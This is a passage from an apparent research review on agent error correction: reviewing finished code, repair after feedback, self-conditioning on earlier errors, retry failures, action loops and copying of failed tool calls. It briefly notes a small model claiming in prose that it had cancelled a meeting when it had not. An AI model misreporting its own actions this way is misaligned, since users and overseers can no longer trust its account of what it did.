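
Agents might do better if they reviewed finished work instead of checking it while they wrote it. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta took wrong solutions from the benchmark and paired each with a correct solution to the same request by the same model. Ten models then each reviewed 2,180 solutions, one at a time, without being told which model had written them. The reviewers could write and run tests.

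The reviewing models were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong solutions. The three GPT models rejected more of the wrong solutions, but also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, rejected the wrong solution and accepted the correct one in only 19% of pairs.

This is much worse than the 61% detection rate in Luo and colleagues' study, but the errors were harder to find. Luo and colleagues counted every error in an agent's first complete solution, including code that failed as soon as the agent ran it. The wrong solutions in the review had already passed the checks of the agents that submitted them. The review's result is a fair guide to how well a second agent can catch what the first missed, but it understates how well agents can tell good code from bad in general.

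### One message that something is wrong

The agents could often repair a mistake once they knew they had made one. In a further experiment, when a request failed, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that external verification had failed and gave it one chance to fix the code before the next request. This raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and three models' gains were small enough to be due to chance.

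How many mistakes the message repaired depends on the measure:

| What counts as a repair | Conversation | Without the message | With one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failed request passes after one repair attempt (five models) | Continued | Not measured | 29–45% |
| A failed request passes after one repair attempt (two models) | Fresh | Not measured | 13% and 17% |
| A newly failing test passes after the next request (ten models) | Fresh | 8–30% | 28–60% |

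The last row gives the clearest comparison because it covers all ten models with and without the message. Its rates are higher partly because it counts single tests, while fixing a failed request may require passing several. The middle row, where rates are low, also includes mistakes that had survived earlier repair attempts in the same chain.

Successful repairs seemed to remove the lasting harm. When agents repaired a mistake in a continued conversation, they failed the next request 3% to 12% of the time, compared with 23% to 31% when they did not repair it. The mistakes that agents repair may occur in easier projects, so the repair may not account for the whole difference.

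Repair attempts also increased the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked, by 3 to 9 percentage points. One likely reason is that each repair started in a fresh conversation, so the agent had to work out from the code what it had built and why.

Telling a model what was wrong helped much more than telling it only that there was an error. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 45% of failed requests in one attempt when the message named the failing tests, compared with 17% when the names were left out. Repeating the message without the names up to four times raised the repair rate only to 29%.

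Other experiments sent the message after correct work. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra changed the code in about 99% of these cases. This was partly because the message told them to fix it, but it also shows how rarely they checked the code and resubmitted it unchanged. The code still passed about 97% of the time, so most of the changes were harmless.

This is the closest these experiments come to giving agents a false error signal. The signal reliably made agents do more work, but they seldom concluded from that work that nothing was wrong.

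### Correcting errors without outside feedback

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reported that models often failed to improve their answers when asked to review them without outside feedback, and sometimes made them worse. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) found that letting models repair their own code often brought only modest gains once the extra computation used for repairs was counted. Repairs succeeded more often when the feedback came from a stronger model or a human programmer. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are so old, but the importance of outside feedback is consistent with the newer experiments.

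Models sometimes seem to leave errors uncorrected because they don't start looking for them. *Self-Correction Bench* uses the term "blind spot" for the gap between how well models correct others' errors and how well they correct their own. Across 14 models that mostly did not reason before answering, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models could correct many of the errors but did not do so without a prompt.

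However, writing "wait" doesn't guarantee a correction. As noted above, such words were more common in failed attempts at Wang's visual puzzles. A model trained to reason may write "wait" whenever it is uncertain, whether or not it then finds the mistake. When the word is added just after a known error, by contrast, there is always a mistake to find.

In the newer BOBA-Bench reviews, the three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong solutions and 37% to 52% of other models' wrong solutions, although nobody told them which were their own. But they also rejected fewer of their own correct solutions than of other models' correct ones. They were therefore more lenient towards their own code in general, and not clearly worse at telling whether it was correct.

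A model that criticises its own work may still repeat the same mistake in its next attempt. In *Illusions of Reflection* (2025), eight models wrote test questions that had to follow a set of rules, criticised them and then tried again. They produced about one valid question out of four at first, and reflection added about one more. The second attempt often broke the same rule as the first. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the extra try, which could succeed even if the model had not understood its mistake.

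## Does one error make the next more likely?

An early error can cause later ones when later steps build on its result. GPT-5 put every page of its website in the wrong folder because one change of directory had failed, although it may have written the pages well. An error could also make the model worse at later steps, so that it makes new mistakes it would otherwise have avoided.

Errors inherited from earlier steps can make up a large share of the total. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) analyses a 64-step run in which later sums depended on earlier ones. The model made its first error at step 14. By the end, 19 steps were wrong because the model had failed to supply a needed value, another 26 were wrong because they used a result that was already wrong, and none were wrong because of a separate arithmetic mistake.

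The other effect is self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to err because its context contains its own earlier errors. To measure it, researchers need a task in which they can tell a new mistake from a wrong result carried forward from an earlier one.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues designed such a task. The model first reads a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, it receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. In the main experiment, it has to answer without writing out any reasoning.

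Suppose the words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64), so the correct running totals are 88, 57 and −7. If the model answers 58 in the second turn and −6 in the third, the third total is wrong, but the model has subtracted 64 correctly. Sinha and colleagues therefore count the third turn as correct when they calculate turn accuracy, which falls only when the model makes a new mistake.

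Almost all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models could look up words and add pairs of numbers almost perfectly when they did each task separately, so the difficulty was keeping track of the total while doing both.

Turn accuracy also fell as the conversation went on. The cause could have been the longer context or the growing number of mistakes in it. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with prepared ones, controlling what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier answers are correct, any drop since turn 1 is due to the longer context. If some are wrong, any further drop is due to the errors, because the context is the same length.

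Both explanations were partly right. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at turn 1 even with an error-free history, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Length alone reduced accuracy much less in larger models. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free. But they too became less accurate as the share of errors rose.

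Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn largely by predicting how a text continues, and a conversation full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total. The same tendency helps a model when the examples in its prompt are correct.

This experiment is good evidence that errors in the context cause further errors, because nothing else about the task changed. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in practice. A capable agent rarely gets half of its steps wrong, so the effect of a few errors in a long history matters most. The experiment varied the number of wrong answers but not their position, so it doesn't show whether a recent error does more harm than an old one.

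### What a rising error rate does to a run

Self-conditioning cannot cause an agent's first error, because the history contains no errors until then. If a single error ruins the task, as the p^t formula assumes, self-conditioning does not change the success rate. It therefore cannot explain why so few runs in the experiment were still error-free after 15 turns. It does affect the success rate when an agent can survive or repair some of its errors.

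As an illustration, suppose that a run can survive two errors but fails at the third. One agent has a constant 2% chance of an error at each step. Another also starts at 2%, but its error rate rises to 4% after one error and 6% after two. The average wait for an error is one divided by the error rate:

| | Constant error rate | Rising error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Steps until the first error | 50 | 50 |
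| Further steps until the second | 50 | 25 |
| Further steps until the third | 50 | 17 |
| Average length of the run | 150 | 92 |

The rising error rate shortens the average run by almost 40%. The effect would be much smaller if each error raised the risk only briefly. In the reasoning traces from *The Deterministic Horizon*, models made an error on 3.1% of steps after a correct step and 8.9% of steps after an error. If only the previous step matters, the long-run error rate e satisfies:

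e = 0.031 × (1 − e) + 0.089 × e

This gives an error rate of 3.3%, barely more than the 3.1% expected if errors had no effect on later steps. Even a nearly threefold increase adds few errors if it lasts for only one step, because errors are rare to begin with. The traces also show only a correlation, since difficult stretches of a problem would produce clusters of errors too.

### A wrong count that persists

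An error can persist in an agent's work without causing new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records, one per message, with thinking turned off. In each reply, the model had to count the records so far, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's replies stayed in the context.

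With nothing else in the messages, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. In another experiment, Serval changed the count in one of the model's replies, around step 100, to a number ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still ten too high about 20 steps later. These later steps would be correct under the running-sum experiment's scoring, because the model kept adding one. This shows that the model relied on its last written count and never checked it against the number of records.

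When every message after the change began with the correct count, all 20 runs returned to that count within two steps, so the model could use better information when it was given some.

The model could also miscount without a planted error. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model miscounted in all 20 of the 400-step runs. In a later experiment with 200 steps, it miscounted in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant text, but in none when each message also gave the correct count after that text. Replacing this reminder with filler of the same length did not help, and the model miscounted in 19 runs. The experimenter supplied the correct count, but an agent would need a reliable source for it.

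Serval also found that the model made mistakes about duplicates more often late in the run, even with no earlier errors in its history. It made 3 such mistakes in the 2,682 steps up to and including step 200, and 5 in the 385 steps after that. A second machine gave similar numbers. These are very few errors, and the later duplicates were harder because the originals were further back. Still, they show why a rising error rate alone is not evidence of self-conditioning.

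### Why thinking models escaped

Qwen3 models that think before answering did not self-condition in the running-sum experiment. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons why thinking models avoided this effect. Reinforcement learning rewards these models for correct results, so they may be less likely to continue patterns in their context. The software also removed the models' reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped them approach each turn afresh. The models did not refer to their earlier answers in the reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected. The models may therefore have avoided the effect by ignoring the wrong totals, which is easier than relying on a history and finding the errors in it.

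Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma3 models still self-conditioned when prompted to reason step by step. These models had not had the same training, and their old reasoning stayed in the context, so the result doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. The researchers also had to generate the earlier reasoning artificially, because the original reasoning would have contradicted the altered answers.

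Asking models to check their previous total in each turn, and recalculate it if necessary, had mixed results. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks used so much text that the models ran out of context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

Removing old turns worked better. Gemma3-12B kept going for longer with only the most recent turns in its context, and it did better the fewer turns were kept. This also made the context shorter, so fewer visible errors may explain only part of the gain. The old turns could be removed because a running total depends only on the previous total and the new word. A coding agent might lose information it still needed if its earlier steps were removed.

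In another long calculation, removing old reasoning hurt performance. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the thinking model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a 128-bit number. This took 196 tool calls, and the model had to carry four numbers from each call to the next. With its earlier reasoning in the context, the model got the right result in 21 of the 34 runs it finished. Another 71 runs, some of them aborted tests, produced no result. Its success rate collapsed when the earlier reasoning was removed. Moving the same words into its visible messages didn't help, as the model then usually failed within the first 24 calls.

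This makes it doubtful that removing old reasoning protects thinking models in general. The Qwen3 models had learned to reason without seeing their earlier reasoning, but gpt-oss-120b seems to depend on having it in the usual place.

Thinking models may also be better at recovering from mistakes they make while reasoning. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that on tasks requiring step-by-step computation, thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as models without thinking. But the models without thinking recovered more often on LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning.

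### Wrong attempts at the same problem

Thinking models are less robust when the context contains a wrong attempt at the problem they are trying to solve. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 of them, including two from the Qwen3 family. They gave each model a problem with one or two wrong solutions and told it to check these before writing its own. The problems were ones that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The table shows accuracy on 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition:

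| Model | No earlier attempt | One wrong attempt | Two wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 85% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 49% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59% | 21% | 25% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% | 37% | 41% |

The strongest models lost little accuracy, and GPT-5 lost none on a set of problems from the 2024 competition. Qwen3-32B lost 13 percentage points when shown one wrong attempt, although thinking models from the same family had been unaffected by a hundred turns of wrong totals in the running-sum task. Each turn of that task requires a new calculation, whereas the wrong attempt here contains a complete line of reasoning about the same question the model has to answer.

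Models often followed the reasoning in an incorrect attempt even when the prompt said that the attempt was incorrect, and in most of the tests their accuracy still fell substantially. In the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, solutions written after a wrong attempt resembled that attempt more closely than solutions written from scratch did. Some models regained their normal accuracy when they had correctly judged the attempt to be wrong, but GPT-OSS-20B did not.

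Most of the wrong attempts came from other models. In a separate test, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually fell as it repeatedly revised its own answers. Its accuracy rose when it instead answered the same problems several times independently and took the most common answer.

Models become less accurate as wrong answers accumulate in their history. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) repeated a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question one to five times in the history of three small models. Depending on the model, accuracy fell by an average of 10% to 42% after one wrong answer and 24% to 62% after five. Five wrong solutions in the history also reduced the accuracy of larger models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on coding problems by an average of 36%.

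Many of the new errors repeated the old one, even though the experimenters had picked the wrong option at random. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small models that have just seen a tool call fail. Repeating an earlier error is a narrower effect than the running-sum result, in which a wrong total in one turn made a different calculation more likely to go wrong.

### Retrying a failed task

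If a failed attempt stays in the context, the next attempt should be less likely to succeed. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, turns this idea into a formula. A task has T steps, and an attempt succeeds only if every step does. The error rate per step is ε₀ in the first attempt and a higher rate, ε₁, in every attempt that follows a failure. The chances of success are then:

first attempt: p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T

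each later attempt: p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T

at least one success in K attempts: 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

Yang applies the formula to published results for the coding agent Verdent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks. Verdent solved 76.1% of the tasks in one attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt had an independent 76.1% chance of success, Verdent would have solved 98.6% within three. To match the actual 81.2%, p₁ has to be only 11.3%. Assuming eight steps per task, Yang calculates that the error rate per step rises 7.1-fold, from 3.4% to 23.9%.

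The formula reproduces the 81.2% almost exactly, but this doesn't test the formula, because Yang used that figure to calculate p₁. Yang also interprets Verdent's phrase "three consecutive attempts" to mean that the attempts shared a context.

Differences in difficulty between tasks could produce the same numbers. Suppose that Verdent always solves 73% of the tasks and has an 11.3% chance on each attempt at the rest, regardless of earlier failures. It would then solve 76.1% in one attempt and 81.2% within three. Difficulty seems to matter a great deal in Yang's other data. USEagent, another agent, solved 33.2% of tasks in one attempt and 49.5% within five fresh attempts. If every task had the same 33.2% chance of being solved on each independent attempt, it would have solved 86.7% within five. Yang attributes this larger gap to difficulty, because the context contained no failed attempts.

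*FC-SWE* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by having a coding agent retry tasks it had failed, either with feedback on the failed attempt or from a fresh start. The original model solved 11.6% of these tasks with feedback and 13.7% from a fresh start. After standard reinforcement learning, it solved 15.7% with feedback and 18.6% from a fresh start.

The failed attempt therefore reduced the chance of success by two or three percentage points. Under Yang's formula, with eight steps per task, this corresponds to a 7% to 9% higher error rate per step, far from seven times as high. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that retries fail mainly because the tasks are hard. Training designed to make use of failures reversed the disadvantage, and the agent then solved 19.0% of the tasks with the feedback and 17.0% without it.

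### Evidence from agents at work

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in a public collection of annotated agent failures. The runs came from ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and GAIA (questions that require web searches and other tools). The researchers counted failures in which the annotators judged that an agent kept repeating earlier mistakes or based its plans on a wrong account of its own progress.

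By one estimate, about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA resembled self-conditioning. In one WebShop run, for example, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. But an agent might do this because it can't find a better approach, whether or not it can see its earlier searches. The collection contains only failed runs, and nobody changed the histories to see whether the agent would act differently. The pattern is therefore common in failures, but its cause is still unknown.

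Wang and colleagues cite figures for SWE-agent, an early coding agent. When it used GPT-4, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after an edit had failed. Some of that drop must occur because difficult edits are more likely to fail in the first place.

Experiments that change what the agent can see give mixed results. In Letta's recovery test, models did worst when they had the full record of a failed attempt. But when Cuadron and Gupta gave agents their own broken code in a fresh conversation, the failure rate did not fall.

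### How far the likeness to people goes

After making an error, people are slightly more likely to make another, and Adkins and colleagues found that they tend to repeat the same mistake. Language models show both tendencies.

The effects in people and models differ most in how they end. People usually returned to normal accuracy after a single correct response. A model's errors remain in its context until the harness removes them, and their effect grows as they accumulate. Pausing may help a person, but it doesn't change the text an agent reads at its next step. Sinha and colleagues note that people tend to get better at a repetitive task with practice, whereas the models in their experiment got worse.

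Cheng and colleagues compare the effect of wrong attempts to anchoring, people's tendency to be influenced by information even after they learn that it is wrong. This may be a closer parallel than the drop in people's accuracy after an error, because a model can do worse after reading another model's mistake, while the participants in the experiments with people had made the mistakes themselves.

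## Why do agents repeat an action that has just failed?

An agent is in an action loop when it repeats an action, or a short sequence of actions, without learning anything new or making progress. For example, it may send a command, receive an error message and send the same command again, even though its context usually contains both the command and the error message. The model may not have understood the message, or it may be copying the failed command, since language models tend to copy text from their context.

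### How common are action loops?

Estimates of how often agents loop depend on what researchers count as a loop. Government AI institutes from several countries ran the *International Joint Testing Exercise* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), which included a test of two unnamed models on hacking challenges. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) analyses an agent that used the model Jev-1.13.0 for household, map-reading and cooking tasks. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen and Gemini models on CodeGym, a set of problems that take many tool calls to solve.

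| Model and tasks | What counts as a loop | Runs with a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Model F, hacking challenges | Identical calls in three or more consecutive turns | 12.4% |
| Model E, hacking challenges | Identical calls in three or more consecutive turns | 28.9% |
| Jev-1.13.0, household tasks | The same action in the same state for at least the third time | 33% |
| Jev-1.13.0, cooking tasks | The same action in the same state for at least the third time | 51% |
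| Jev-1.13.0, map-reading tasks | The same action in the same state for at least the third time | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B, CodeGym | One call that repeats any earlier call and gets the same result | 29.0% |

The definition in the hacking test ignores results, so it can count sensible repeats. In one example, an agent submitted "HEAD NORTH" three times in a row. If each command moved the agent further north, it was making progress. The CodeGym definition avoids this problem by requiring the same result, but it counts a run even if the only repeat was harmless. *TIDE* (2026) instead tracks the state of the environment. Leaving a state and returning to it, for example by opening the wrong cupboard and closing it again, counts as a loop only if the agent immediately repeats the same cycle.

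Runs with loops fail more often. Across six Qwen and Gemini models, Chen and colleagues found that 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. Hard tasks could cause both the loops and the failures, but loops can also use up much of a run. In *Stop Going in Circles*, repeated steps made up 48% of steps in failed household tasks and 88% in failed map-reading tasks. Still, 14 of the 44 household runs with repeated steps succeeded, so some agents get out of loops.

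A model can have a low loop rate because it gives up early, rather than because it adapts well. In the hacking test, Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs, often before it could repeat itself for long, while Model E gave up in fewer than 10%. Model E wrote nearly the same reasoning in consecutive steps in 55.3% of its runs, compared with 3.6% for Model F. In one run, an agent tried to give up because the system was not responding, and then tried to give up again in the same words.

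These figures don't measure how likely an agent is to leave a loop. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by freezing real runs with repetitive histories and having various models choose the next action. Another model, o4-mini, judged that the action clearly failed to take the history into account in 23% of cases for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 35% for GPT-4o and 59% for Llama-3.1-70B. The judge agreed with human ratings only 76% of the time in a wider sample, and all of these models are now old, but the results still show that models differed greatly when given the same histories.

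### Measuring the effect of a failure record

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan tested whether recording a failed action makes a model less likely to write it again. The measure is called corrective gain:

corrective gain = log(probability of the failed action before the attempt) − log(probability of the same action with the failure in the context)

Suppose a model had a 2% chance of writing a certain call. If the chance falls to 0.5% after the call fails, the corrective gain is ln(0.02) − ln(0.005) = 1.39. If it rises to 10%, the gain is −1.61. A positive gain means the record makes repetition less likely, and a negative gain means more likely. Long actions have lower probabilities and larger changes, so Gumaan also divides the gain by the number of tokens in the action.

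The experiment used six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In the main environment, a simulated office, a model can look up contacts, write files and schedule meetings. Gumaan introduced mistakes into correct tool calls, such as a misspelled tool name or a date in the wrong format, then gave each model the same task history with and without the failed call and its error message. Gumaan calculated the models' probabilities for a given call directly, so the models did not have to generate anything.

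The average gain was negative for all six models, at about −1.03 per token, which means that each token of the failed call became, on average, about 2.8 times as likely after the failure. Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the probability among the four rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

If the models had always chosen the most likely next token, they would have produced the exact failed call in 19% of cases on average after the failure, and in none before it. The two smallest models would have repeated the call in 43% and 41% of cases, while Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B would never have repeated it. A failure can make the same call much more likely without making it the most likely option.

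### Copying or misunderstanding?

A failure record contains both the text of the call and the news that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one that acknowledged the call without giving its result, or with a message that the call had succeeded. Another version described the failure but left out the call itself. The table shows the average change across the six models:

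| What the context contains | Rise in log-probability of the failed call |
|---|---|
| The call and a neutral message | 14.5 |
| The call and a success message | 16.6 |
| The call and its error message | 17.4 |
| A description of the failure, without the call | 4.1 |

The neutral message produced 83% of the full effect, so most of the rise came from having the call in the context. The call was slightly more likely after a failure than after a success. Gumaan suggests that this is because an error message often names the tool and the argument again. If the models had made good use of the error message, the call would have been much less likely after a failure.

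Copying also made the correct call more likely, because the correct call shares most of its text with the failed one. But the correct call's log-probability rose by only 4.3, much less than the failed call's.

In a second environment, three of the models had to repair short Python programs and saw the interpreter's real output. The gain was again about −1 per token. The error messages made the models slightly less likely to write the faulty program again, but copying increased that likelihood by much more.

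Further tests on two of the models support the copying explanation. Making the error message shorter or more detailed had no clear effect, even when the message named the correct argument. Quoting the failed call inside the error message, as many tools do, raised the log-probability of a repeat by 0.7. A second identical failure raised it by another 3.3, even though repeated failure should be stronger evidence against an action.

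### Four remedies

Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 office tasks with up to six steps each. The model always chose the most likely next token. Besides the standard harness, Gumaan tested four remedies:

- an instruction not to repeat a failed call
- a short description of each failure in place of the call and its error message
- a ban that prevents the model from generating the text of a call that has already failed
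- a clean retry, in which the harness deletes the failed call and its error message

| Harness | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeat an earlier failed one | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Instruction | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Ban | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Clean retry | 33% | 80% | 67% |

The clean retry caused the most repetition because it restored the context that had led to the failed call. A model that always picks the most likely token produces the same output from the same text, so it repeats the call until it runs out of steps. Fresh starts can still work for most agents, because they choose tokens partly at random and can act differently the second time. In the coding experiment described earlier, agents did slightly better from a fresh start than with feedback on their failed attempt.

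The ban reduced repetition most reliably, but it did not help the model solve more tasks. In one run, the model had converted 88 kilometres to miles and was trying to save the result in a file, but it wrote a piece of Python code where the tool needed a plain value. Under the standard harness, it made the same faulty call five times. Under the ban, it changed the call by adding pieces of the error message as an extra argument, but it kept the faulty part.

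The description also seemed to reduce repetition, although with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance. Its effect on the model's probabilities was much clearer, and a bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well. The instruction, by contrast, made no clear difference to repetition, but the model solved 14 tasks with it instead of 10. Gumaan offers no firm explanation for this.

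Repeating failed calls less often did not make the model more successful, partly because it had other problems. In 18% of its actions, it wrote ordinary prose instead of a tool call, for example saying that it had cancelled a meeting when it had not. Gumaan concludes that the context should change after a failure, but not by adding the failed call itself. This is sound advice for very small models, though the free runs tested only one of them.

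### Do larger models behave the same way?

Woo and colleagues calculated corrective gain, defined the same way, for models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. A positive value again means that a repeat has become less likely. The gain averaged +0.45 per token in the smaller models (3 to 35 billion parameters) and +0.52 in the larger ones (27 to 70 billion), so each token of the failed call became roughly 40% less likely on average after the failure. In about 12% of cases the gain was negative, meaning that a repeat became more likely.

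Model size probably explains part of the difference. In Gumaan's experiment, gains were less negative for larger models from the same family, because they copied less. A line fitted to all six models reaches a gain of zero at about 38 billion parameters, but this estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which model is left out. Gumaan therefore advises against using the line to predict where the effect ends.

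The two experiments also used different kinds of failed calls. Gumaan altered correct calls to make them fail, so the models were unlikely to write them initially, and the probability of writing them could rise a lot. Many of the calls in the later experiment were probably reasonable but failed because of a fault, such as a temporarily unavailable service. If a model is already very likely to write a call, the probability can fall a lot but can hardly rise. Some of the change from negative to positive may therefore come from the choice of calls. Testing small and large models on the same calls would show how much.

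A positive gain isn't always good either. In the experiment by Woo and colleagues, a third of the errors were temporary faults, for which the right response was to repeat the call. When the error message arrived in the usual way, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call too rarely, in at most 37% of these cases, and Qwen3-8B never did. When the error could not be fixed, the same five models always stopped.

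Llama-3.1-8B was the exception. It repeated the call after 98% of the temporary faults, but it also kept calling tools after 98% of the errors it could not fix, so its high retry rate was not a response to the type of error. It usually stopped after repeated failures, in 41 of 60 cases with two failed calls in its history and in 58 with three. In Gumaan's small models, by contrast, each further failure made a repeat more likely.

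The corrective gain figures for larger models come from an exploratory analysis that left out the Gemma 4 models, whose text format did not suit the method. They are still good evidence that a failure record does not generally make larger models more likely to repeat the failed call. Copying may explain some of the negative gains. Woo and colleagues measured only the total effect, so it isn't known whether larger models copy less, make better use of error messages, or both.

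### Loops without a record of the action

Larger models still get into loops, and one reason is that the harness has removed the record of what they did. Chen and colleagues made two versions of each of 300 histories from Qwen3-8B's runs, one with the latest completed call and its result and one without them. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples when the record was there and 48.8% when it was missing. These calls had not necessarily failed, but the effect resembles that of the clean retry. Without the record, the model can make the call again for the same reason it made it the first time.

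In long tasks, harnesses often shorten the history, which can make loops more common. When the harness summarised the history each time it passed 4,096 tokens, the share of Qwen3-8B's runs with a loop rose from 29.0% to 57.3%. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it rose to 64.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped less often than the other Gemini models when it had the full history, but summaries made its loops 2.9 times as common.

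Missing records cannot explain all the loops, since more than a quarter of runs looped even when the model had the full history. In 25.2% of the runs with summaries, the model repeated a call that was still verbatim in its context.

In one of these runs, an agent had to count groups of online servers on a grid. It searched for a server it had not yet visited, received the coordinates of one, and ran the same search twice more. The result never changed because the agent had not marked the server as visited. The search tool worked correctly each time, so there was no error message. The agent got out of the loop when it marked the server.

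Blocking repeated calls does not address this cause. When the harness refused these calls and returned the earlier result, Qwen3-8B still attempted a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the block (69.8%). Chen and colleagues therefore trained the model to prefer the action that had ended the loop.

### A puzzle in which false feedback helped

If an unchanging context keeps an agent in a loop, changing the context might help, even if the new information is wrong. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) found some evidence for this with a mechanical puzzle that has four moving parts, each with two positions. Some parts block others in ways the agent has to discover. The agent chooses one part to move at each step and has 20 steps to free a target part.

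The first experiment used a real robot controlled by OpenAI's model o1. The model solved the puzzle in 8 of 10 trials whether it received camera images or an exact description of the parts' positions. It misread the outcome of its actions far more often with images (22% compared with 5%), but it needed 11 steps to reach that success rate with images and 15 with the description. With only ten trials for each type of input, the difference in steps could easily be due to chance.

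Zenkri and Brock then tested the effect of wrong information directly. They gave GPT-4o a simulated version of the puzzle and sometimes reported the opposite of what its action had done, such as that a part had not moved when it had. The false reports did not change how the puzzle worked. They ran 30 trials at each of seven error rates, from 0% to 60%. GPT-4o solved 23.3% of the puzzles when every report was true and about 66% when 40% of the reports were false. Its success rate fell at higher error rates.

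Loops also became less common when some reports were false. Zenkri and Brock counted a loop whenever the same sequence of at least three actions occurred twice in a trial. About 80% of trials contained a loop when the reports were accurate, and this share was about a quarter lower when 40% were false. Zenkri and Brock suggest that an accurate report after a failed move shows the same state as before, so the model has no reason to try something else. A false report changes what the model reads and may interrupt the repetition.

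False reports raised GPT-4o's success rate in the experiment, but the evidence that they did so by preventing loops is weaker. The agent may have looped less partly because it solved the puzzle sooner. A trial ends when the agent solves the puzzle, so successful trials are often shorter and leave less time for any sequence to occur twice. The definition of a loop is also very broad for this puzzle. With four parts to choose from, there are only 64 possible sequences of three actions, and a 20-step trial contains 18 overlapping sequences, so even an agent that chose at random would usually repeat one.

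Adding variety is also less likely to help when an agent has more than four actions to choose from. In the hacking test, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Model E made about 142% more different tool calls at the highest setting than at the lowest, but its average score was 39% lower. Most possible commands in a hacking challenge are useless, so an agent that stops repeating itself still has to find one that works.

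## Do agents change strategy when an approach keeps failing?

An agent can stop repeating an action and still be stuck, because each new action may rest on the same false assumption. Toh and colleagues describe an example from ScrambleToolBench, where meaningless tool names sometimes move to other tools between tasks. Qwen 3.6 27B had been searching for files with a tool named fn_fc40. After the name moved, calls to it returned empty lists. The agent tried different search patterns, reasoning at one point that the file name might end in a number, but it kept calling fn_fc40. Counting only identical calls as loops could miss this run.

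*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an agent dropping its assumption. GPT-5.5 had to build a Java application that reads its database settings from a file. A hidden setting in the environment overrode that file and pointed to a missing script, so the program compiled but crashed on startup. In one run, the agent read the error, found the override and set the connection inside the application itself. If it had still believed that the file controlled the connection, it might have kept editing the file.

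### When the rule changes without warning

The simplest tests of this ability, versions of the card-sorting test described earlier, have produced conflicting results. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), every model was much less accurate than people, and the models' perseverative errors did not become less frequent the longer a new rule had been in force. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reports the opposite for models that can process images, which the first study did not test.

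A model can score low on such a test for reasons other than continuing to use an old rule. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) therefore counts perseverative errors separately from mistakes made after three correct answers in a row, which suggest that the model found the new rule but then stopped following it.

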